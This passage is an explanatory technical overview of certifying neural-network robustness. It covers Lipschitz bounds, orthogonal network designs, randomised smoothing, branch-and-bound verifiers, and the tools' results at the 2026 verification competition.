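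The tent map T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) shows why the product overestimates. Its first layer has factor 1 and its second has factor 2 + 4 = 6, so the product is 6. But the slope of T is never more than 2 in size, because the two terms partly cancel where both ReLUs are active. For 20 copies in a row, the product is 6²⁰ and the true constant is 2²⁰, so the product is 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times too large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example with two layers, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

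In the Euclidean norm, the product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analysed layers that stretch one random direction far more than all the others. Each ReLU layer then makes the product too large by a factor of at least about π, or about 97 in total for five weight layers. They also trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a fine grid search over gradients finds the true constant quite accurately. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6, and with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17.1. For the image network AlexNet, the product was about 36 million.

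Even the factor for a single layer can be underestimated, which is unsafe because it makes every certified radius too large. The power method, the usual way to compute a largest singular value, approaches it from below, and Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early gives an underestimate. They recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

### Semidefinite bounds

For any two inputs to a network, let Δz be the difference between the values entering one of its ReLUs and Δy the difference between the values leaving it. The product bound uses only |Δy| ≤ |Δz|. But a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so Δy also has the same sign as Δz, or is zero. For the function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), using only the sizes of the changes gives a constant of 5. Using their signs as well lowers it to 3, because the outputs of the two ReLUs can't change in opposite directions.

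*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) turned this idea into LipSDP. The method writes the slope condition for each neuron as the quadratic inequality Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0, multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number, and adds them up. It then looks for the multipliers that prove the smallest Euclidean constant. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. The matrix grows with every layer, which makes the method slow for deep networks. ECLipsE replaces the large program with one small program per layer, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends it to bounded regions. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. It also describes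 EP-LipSDP, a reformulation that keeps LipSDP's best bound but solves an eigenvalue problem instead.

Kuang and colleagues timed several bounds on a digit classifier with three layers of width 100. The product was 26.78. ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. They also tried a simpler method, which uses the fact that dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the product but not the network's output. Searching for the numbers that make the product smallest took 31 seconds and lowered it to 21.94, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

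Semidefinite bounds can be loose because they ignore the biases. The true constant of ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) is 1, since both ReLUs switch on at x = 0. But ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10) has the same weights and a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 5, so any bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 3. In the tent map, moving the threshold of the second ReLU from 1/2 to −1/2 produces a slope of −4, so any such bound for 20 composed tent maps is at least 4²⁰, about a million times the true constant. Kuang and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks, ignoring the biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the width at every layer.

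### What a loose constant costs

If the known L is c times the smallest constant, a grid over n varying inputs needs about cⁿ times as many cells as it would with the smallest constant. The product bound for the digit classifier is about 1.5 times the ECLipsE bound, so using it would make the grid about 25 times as large with eight varying pixels and more than 10¹³⁷ times as large with all 784 varying. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, the product bound is about 1,126 times too large, so the grid would have about 1.3 million times as many cells as necessary.

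Overestimating the constant affects the one-evaluation test much less, because the certified radius only shrinks by a factor of c. But if a small overestimate makes this test fail and the only alternative is a grid, many more evaluations are needed. In the CIFAR-10 example, a bound 10% above a true constant of 3 raises the number of evaluations from one to about 10⁹²⁵.

### Constants for a smaller region

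To verify a box, we need a constant that only has to be valid inside the box, and the network may be much steeper elsewhere. For a ReLU network, we find such a constant by working out which ReLUs can't switch within the box. Each of these has a fixed slope of 0 or 1, so we only have to treat the slopes of the others as unknown.

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP method computes such a local constant exactly. It describes the network and its gradient by linear constraints, with one 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that can switch, and passes them to a mixed-integer solver. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but the exact value can be used to measure the accuracy of faster methods. In the next table, the digit networks distinguish ones from sevens and have 784 inputs and 60 ReLUs, and their constants are computed over boxes of radius 0.1. The synthetic networks have ten inputs and 70 ReLUs,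 and their constants are computed over the whole unit cube.

| Method | Result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layers | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |
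| CLEVER | estimate | 21 s | −37% | +28% |

FastLip and the linear relaxation do well on small boxes, where few ReLUs can switch, and badly on the whole cube. LipSDP bounds a global Euclidean constant, so it is at a disadvantage on small boxes in another norm. CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients. Its estimate for the digit networks is too low, so a certificate based on it could be false.

Exact methods remain limited to small networks. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents a semidefinite bound and a test that can confirm the bound is exact. They found the bound intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input in question. *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) notes that LipMIP's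 floating-point arithmetic can also introduce errors. Their algorithm encloses every rounding error in an interval, but it doesn't scale to large networks either.

Splitting the region can make local constants smaller. The safe network from earlier, m(x) = 2 + 5·ReLU(x) on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, has a global constant of 5. With that constant, an evaluation at −0.25 proves only that the margin is at least 0.75 on the left half. But the ReLU is inactive there, so the local constant is 0 and the same evaluation proves that the margin is exactly 2. On the right half the local constant is still 5. The margin at 0.25 is 3.25, and subtracting 5 × 0.25 gives a lower bound of 2, so two evaluations are enough to find the exact minimum over the whole interval.

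As a region shrinks around a point, the smallest local Lipschitz constant approaches the size of the gradient at that point, which usually isn't zero. Xu and Sivaranjani found that their computed bounds do too. But once no ReLU can switch in the region, the network is affine there and its minimum over the region has a simple formula.

How much local constants help depends on the network. They help greatly with the bump that is hard for every black-box method, provided they are exact. In the CIFAR-10 box, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bump is 0.02 wide. Cutting every axis in half gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, each about 0.031 wide. If the bump is at the centre of one of them, a black-box method may need about 10⁹²⁵ queries to find it. With exact local constants, we can cut the box in half across one axis and prove the half without the bump safe with one evaluation, because its local constant is 0. We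 then cut the other half across the next axis, and after 3,072 cuts only the cell with the bump is left. But practical methods compute upper bounds on local constants, and these may stay above 0 in the flat half.

By contrast, the function f that encodes a 3-SAT formula has a slope of 1 near almost every point, so its local constant is 1 on every region, however small.

### Building the constant into the network

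Designers can build a bound on L into the architecture instead of measuring L after training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most such networks use orthogonal matrices, whose inverse is their transpose. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves all Euclidean distances, so no slack arises from a mismatch between the directions that successive matrices stretch most.

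Ordinary training would soon destroy this property, since adding a gradient step to an orthogonal matrix usually gives one that isn't orthogonal. Brau and colleagues list ten ways around this. One of them is the Cayley transform. The network stores an unrestricted square matrix θ and computes

A = θ − θᵀ and Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. It then uses Q as the weight matrix. For example, let θ be a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees.

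Q is always orthogonal because Aᵀ = −A. Transposing Q therefore gives (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors can be multiplied in any order, so in the product QᵀQ each one cancels against its inverse, leaving I. The matrix I + A always has an inverse, because xᵀAx = 0 for every x and so xᵀ(I + A)x is the squared length of x. Since every θ gives an orthogonal Q, training can change θ freely. After training, Q can be computed once and stored. For a convolution layer, the same transform works on each spatial frequency separately.

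The choice of activation also affects how tight the bound is. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two weight layers has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of √2, so the product of these constants gives a bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. Scaling the layers down until the product is 1 would make the network compute |x|/2 instead. Designers therefore often replace ReLU with the absolute value or with sorting neurons in pairs, since neither operation shrinks the vector.

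A known constant helps little if the margins are tiny. If the score vector has constant 1 in the Euclidean norm, an image passes the one-evaluation test at radius r when its margin is greater than √2·r. Training can aim for this by adding a penalty of max(0, √2·r − margin) for each image. Because the constant is fixed, training can't increase the margin just by making the network steeper, as happened with Preciado's contraction metrics.

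These constraints no longer slow training much. *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library for such layers, reports about 10% extra time on ImageNet compared with ordinary convolutions. Kuang and colleagues argue that special matrices may not be necessary. They trained networks with a limit on the product of the layer norms and used cosine and sine activations, which together preserve small distances everywhere. For most of the limits they tried, these networks achieved a lower classification loss than four established designs. The product is a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks, but training with a limit on the product can remove much of the slack.

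### What certified networks achieve

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest networks of this kind, with up to two billion parameters. They keep each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it at every training step by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. To avoid slow convolutions, they let pixels interact only through shifts. This design follows from their proof that a one-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. A LipNeXt layer shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place.

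The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly, and the percentage that it also certified at each of three Euclidean radii. The generated images are extra training data from a diffusion model. BRONet, a convolutional design from 2025, held most of the previous records.

| Network | Generated images | Correct | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
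|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network classified 57.0% of the images correctly and certified 41.2% at radius 36/255. BRONet with generated images had reached 52.3% and 40.7%, so most of the improvement was in ordinary accuracy. A second LipNeXt network, trained for radius 1, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%. The best earlier network in that comparison, with 51 million parameters, had reached 18.8% and 14.2%.

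These radii are small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by one brightness step moves it a Euclidean distance of √3072/255, or about 55/255, so a certificate at radius 36/255 doesn't cover even that change. Covering every change of up to eight steps per value would require a radius of about 1.74, about 12 times the 36/255 radius. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

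The largest LipNeXt network classified 11% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but without a certificate at radius 36/255. Some may have an adversarial example within that radius and others may be safe, but the test doesn't distinguish between them. A constant of 1 doesn't make undecided cases easy to settle by other methods either, because the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas have the same constant.

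The certificates also assume that the constant is 1. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so whether this holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole procedure. Hu and colleagues also approximate the matrix exponential in each update and restore exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data. An error in the constant can invalidate many certificates at once. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flaws in an earlier certifier led it to certify 98.42% of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although more than the remaining 1.58% of digits had adversarial examples within that radius.

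### Is the lost accuracy inherent?

With two classes, a classifier can in principle have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. For any classifier, the Euclidean distance to its decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its sign gives the same classification. The size of its value at any input is exactly the safe radius there, so one evaluation is enough to certify that radius. Brau and colleagues describe networks trained to approximate such functions.

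Residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for networks with several outputs.

Finding a suitable network is hard. Unless P = NP, no fast procedure can turn every ReLU network into a small network that computes d, because a single evaluation of that small network would solve the verification problem for Euclidean balls, which is NP-hard. The disagreement is about learning a good approximation from data, which this argument doesn't rule out.

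The LipNeXt experiments support the view that larger models and more data can recover much of the loss. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, however, quadrupling the number of parameters without extra data lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, and adding generated images reversed it.

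Other evidence suggests that more training data alone will raise certified accuracy only slowly. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Networks without certificates also lose accuracy under attack. The best one that Brau and colleagues cite is 74% accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images after more than 10²¹ training operations. Its developers estimate that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations.

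Some loss is unavoidable when two images with different correct labels are less than 2r apart. The balls of radius r around them overlap, so no classifier can be both correct and robust at that radius on both images. At r = 36/255, 2r is about 0.28, which is roughly the effect of changing every value by 1.3 brightness steps. Photographs that similar rarely show different objects, so overlap between classes can hardly explain the loss at this radius. More likely, current training methods fail to find the better networks that exist.

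### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing provides a known constant for any network, including ones that are far too large or too steep for the other methods. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a particular class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the original network is. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer can't change within a radius of

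(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

The probabilities are averages over n-dimensional noise, so in practice we can only estimate them by sampling. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on n, which is why the method works for large images. But the guarantee is then statistical and applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. If σ = 0.5 and the network assigns the same class to all of 10,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.9993, which certifies a radius of 1.60. If it does so for all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91.

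According to Hu and colleagues, the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%, and each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, compared with one run for a network with a built-in constant. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a locally linear version of the network.

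## How do today's exact verifiers avoid the grid, and where do they stall?

Most networks are too steep for a single evaluation to certify them and have too many inputs for a grid. Exact verifiers instead use the weights to compute a lower bound on the margin over a region, and they split the region only where that bound fails to settle the question. In 2026 this method verified a network with about 150,000 inputs, but most tools could prove nothing about a much smaller network with six inputs.

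### Bound propagation on three neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and three ReLUs that receive the values

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z₃ = −x₁.

Let the margin be m = 2.75 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 3·ReLU(z₃). Its minimum is 0.75, reached wherever x₁ = 1, so the network is safe. Its smallest Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 5. With that constant, one evaluation at the centre, where m = 2.75, proves only that m ≥ −2.25. Proving safety with a uniform grid takes 25 evaluations.

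Interval bound propagation starts from the ranges of z₁ and z₂, which are both [−2, 2]. The first two ReLUs output at most 2 each and the third at least 0, so m ≥ 2.75 − 2 − 2 = −1.25. This bound is too pessimistic because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, so z₁ and z₂ can't both equal 2 for the same input.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of such relations. For z between −2 and 2, the upper edge of the triangle relaxation is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. If we replace the first two ReLUs with this line and the third with its lower bound of 0, we get

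m ≥ 2.75 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.75 − x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the bound over the whole box is now −0.25, which is much closer to the true value but still does not prove the property.

The lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1, and we used α = 0 for the third ReLU. With α = 1, the formula becomes 0.75 − 4x₁, which falls to −3.25. In a deep network, every undecided ReLU has its own α, and the best values depend on one another. α,β-CROWN, currently the strongest verifier, searches for good values by gradient ascent. A poor search can loosen the final bound, but the bound stays valid because every allowed α gives a valid one.

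### Two ways to split

If the bound is negative, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. It discards the parts with positive bounds and divides the others again. Meanwhile, it looks for inputs with negative margins, since finding one ends the search immediately.

One way to divide the problem is to cut the input box. Suppose we cut the example at x₁ = 0. In the half with negative x₁, z₁ and z₂ range only from −2 to 1, and the lower bound rises to about 1.42. In the other half they range from −1 to 2, and the third ReLU is always inactive. The upper line there is ReLU(z) ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, so

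m ≥ 2.75 − 4(x₁ + 1)/3 ≥ 0.08.

Both bounds are positive, so two boxes are enough for a proof that took 25 boxes with the grid. Input splitting is like using a grid with cells of different sizes, where each cell has its own bound instead of L.

The other way is to split on a ReLU. A ReLU is undecided in a region if its input can be either positive or negative there, and all three ReLUs in the example are undecided. Suppose we split on the first, whose input is z₁. If z₁ is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, and the bound is 1.75 − z₂/2, which is at least 0.75. If z₁ is positive, the ReLU outputs z₁, and the bound still falls to −0.25 at the corner (1, 1). Splitting this case on z₂ gives two cases with bounds of 0.75, which completes the proof.

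With u undecided ReLUs there can be 2ᵘ cases, or eight here, but the search needed only three. Once every ReLU is decided, the network is affine and a linear program finds its exact minimum. ReLU splitting therefore always ends with a correct answer, at least in exact arithmetic. Input splitting, like the grid, may never reach an answer when the minimum is exactly zero, as it is for the earlier network |x − 1/3|. Splitting on a ReLU gives the case x ≥ 1/3, where the margin is x − 1/3, and the linear program returns a minimum of zero.

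A verifier also has to use the assumption that defines each case. Suppose we had split on z₃ first. In the case z₃ ≥ 0, the formula is 0.75 − 4x₁, which is −3.25 at x₁ = 1, even though x₁ can't be positive in this case. Because z₃ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₃ for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the formula, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 4, the x₁ terms cancel and the bound is 0.75. This is the β in α,β-CROWN, which searches for these multipliers too.

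In the case z₃ < 0, the old ranges of z₁ and z₂ again give a bound of −0.25. Recomputing the ranges for x₁ > 0, which this case implies, gives the earlier bound of 0.08. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that uses the constraints of a case to discard parts of its region and tighten the ranges inside the network. It works with both kinds of split. On networks that prove the stability of a controller, it reduced the problem size and the running time by more than half.

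### When to use which split

Halving the input box along one axis shrinks the range of nearly every neuron when there are two inputs, but has very little effect when there are 3,072. If a first-layer neuron depends equally on all 3,072, the cut narrows its range by one part in 6,144. Halving every axis produces about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive, by contrast, removes all the slack from that neuron and tightens the bounds in later layers.

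Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs when a network has few inputs, and ReLUs when it has many inputs. PyRAT roughly follows this pattern, according to Kaulen and colleagues, splitting inputs on smaller networks and problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once. Input splitting can be better even for a large network, because a network with only two inputs may have thousands of undecided ReLUs.

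The order of the splits also matters. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes an early tool that computes quick bounds for every possible split and picks the split with the tightest ones. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from programs that solve logical formulas: when a combination of decisions leads to a contradiction, it records the combination and never tries it again. If "ReLU 1 active and ReLU 7 inactive" has been ruled out, for example, every later case that contains both can be skipped.

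### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had the year before, solving 3,164 instances (94%) correctly. PyRAT came third with 2,679 and NeuralSAT fourth with 2,637.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 correct answers and no wrong ones. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. The individual techniques, as described, are familiar from older tools, so the result mainly shows how quickly people can now build a competitive verifier with an AI agent.

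The next table shows the share of instances that three of the tools solved on seven benchmarks, ordered by the number of inputs. An instance counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
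| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 79% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89% | 55% |
| VGG-16 | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

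The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every image that basic linear bound propagation could already verify. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The time limits also differ, with 100 seconds per instance for these three benchmarks and an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

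The table deliberately omits one result from a tool called ACT, which reported that all 200 vision transformer instances were safe, taking about a second for each. No other tool proved more than 123. ACT's answers may be right, but a benchmark with almost no counterexamples can't reveal wrong "holds" answers, and ACT received penalties for seven answers on another benchmark and three on ACAS Xu.

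### Does the number of inputs decide?

The leading tools in the table solved every instance with 100 inputs or fewer, which seems to support the idea that low dimension makes verification easy. Checking a property of the ACAS Xu networks, which the Reluplex paper introduced, originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, gave the right answer on all 32 lattice networks using just sampling and local search, but by the hidden-bump argument, its "holds" answers aren't proofs.

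Among the image networks, the share of instances solved doesn't consistently fall as the number of inputs rises. VGG-16 has almost 50 times as many inputs as the CIFAR-100 networks, but α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances. The vision transformers have the same number of inputs as the CIFAR-100 networks and far fewer parameters, yet the tools solved a smaller share of their instances. Filtering accounts for some of these differences, but input dimension alone can't explain them.

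A much smaller benchmark, not included in the table, tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Its network has six inputs and only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of which were safe. No other tool proved any of those 68 safe, though the time limit was short, averaging 27 seconds.

The clearest evidence comes from a benchmark called ReLUSplitter. It takes a network and rewrites it into another that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. One way to do this uses the identity

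z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

If z ranges from 1 to 3, ReLU(z) is always active, but both ReLUs on the right are undecided. The rewritten network has the same inputs, minimum margin and smallest Lipschitz constant as the original, so it's equally hard for any black-box method, but it can be much harder for a white-box verifier. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, which included some of the original networks, while PyRAT solved 78%.

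### Why a small box with many inputs can be easy

A white-box verifier's work depends on how many ReLUs are undecided and how much slack they add, and having more inputs doesn't necessarily increase either. In VGG-16, a neuron in the first layer takes input from only a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 of the 150,528 inputs. Suppose its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1 and each input can change by up to 1/255. The value entering its ReLU can then change by at most 27 × 0.1/255, or about 0.011, so the ReLU is decided unless that value was already within 0.011 of zero.

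The ranges grow from layer to layer, so more ReLUs become undecided deeper in the network. But if only 20 are undecided in total, there are at most about a million cases, whatever the number of inputs.

The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 27 seconds on 15 of the 18 instances and 1,051 to 1,103 seconds on the other three. Vibecheck solved one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none. α,β-CROWN's 100% in the table would have been 83% with the limit of 100 seconds per instance used for the other image networks.

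Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a robot's image classifier tolerates a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Its images have 5,376 values, and three tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. Each proof covers only a tiny movement, though, and a wider box would leave more ReLUs undecided.

### Why a small network can be hard

The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark come from random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables. Each network has one hidden layer with at most 700 ReLUs. Its first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and its second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed the benchmark to find bugs in verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance.

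α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. Others did well only on the 50 satisfiable formulas. NNV and n2v found a satisfying input for every one of those but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable. ACT proved this for one formula and nnenum for three. These networks have far fewer inputs than networks that classify photographs, and most of the tools that failed on them proved properties of much larger networks elsewhere in the competition.

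The network f from the earlier hardness proof, which takes the minimum over all clauses of each clause's largest literal, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a verifier splits the inputs at 1/2 and uses intervals to bound each maximum and minimum. At the start every clause could reach 1, so the upper bound on f is 1. Restricting x₁ to its lower half doesn't lower this bound, because a clause that contains X₁ can still reach 1 through its other two variables. The bound falls to 1/2 only when all three variables of some clause are in the halves that make its literals small. The verifier can therefore discard a box only when the choices so far make a clause false.

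This is the oldest way of solving 3-SAT, in which the solver chooses values one variable at a time and goes back when a clause fails. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses and three variables, the verifier needs eight boxes, as many as the grid. With more variables, it can often discard a box before fixing all of them, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially.

The perfect scores are consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns how solving time grows with the size of the formula. The four tools clearly avoided most of the 10³⁰ cells that a grid needs for 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN proved several of the unsatisfiable instances in about a second. But random formulas with 100 variables are small for specialised 3-SAT solvers, and the competition didn't test larger ones.

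### How far a verifier gets without splitting

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a minimal tool, SuperSimple, to show which problems don't need sophisticated methods. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent on the margin. If that fails, it computes linear bounds, improves them by adjusting the α values, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are still negative. It never splits, and it ran without a graphics processor.

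SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46%, and came ninth. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs of safety, 27% as many. The black-box setting has the same asymmetry between finding counterexamples and proving safety. On a set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so that benchmark is no longer very informative about the best tools. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it proved nothing, as expected after the filtering.

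Gradient search can fail too. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains unsafe networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39.

König saw a similar imbalance when testing eight exact verifiers on 79 image networks, with changes of up to 0.012 per pixel. Together, the three tools that use graphics processors solved 2,364 of the 2,500 problems with CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, finding counterexamples in 2,262 and proving safety in only 102.

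König ran every tool with its default settings, whereas competitors can tune theirs to each benchmark. The tools also had different strengths. Of 2,500 problems on digit classifiers with ReLUs, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five tools that run on CPUs, but only 42 were solved by all five. A ranking by total score doesn't show this, and someone verifying a specific network may do better by trying several tools.

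### Where the best tools stall

Kaulen also measured how often α,β-CROWN runs out of time. He trained six convolutional networks with a method meant to make verification easier, then ran the tool on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The rate varied widely between networks with the same number of inputs.

| CIFAR-10 network | Change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Timed out |
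|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network was slightly more accurate, but α,β-CROWN certified fewer images for it and timed out more than twice as often. The wide network's true robustness could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it may well be the better network, but the verifier can't determine this in the time allowed.

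The networks trained for 8/255 caused fewer timeouts even though each box was four times as wide along every axis. This is partly because they misclassify more images, which need no search. But even among correctly classified images, the timeout rate for the standard network falls from 7.9% to 2.3%, probably because training for a larger radius leaves fewer undecided ReLUs. Training for a larger radius also makes the networks considerably less accurate.

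Kaulen turned 60 of these problems into a competition benchmark, deliberately including many of the hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the benchmark, Vibecheck 55% and PyRAT 27%. The tools were also tested on 45 instances from traffic-sign classifiers that replace ReLU with the sign function. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, but no tool proved any of the other nine safe. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1, so a network built from it generally has no Lipschitz constant.

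### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Like Lipschitz certificates, the proofs of exact verifiers usually assume real arithmetic. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A processor and a graphics card may add the same numbers in different orders and compute different signs for a very small margin.

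Most verifiers also round their own calculations. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for this rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. Users may therefore have to choose between speed and a stricter guarantee.

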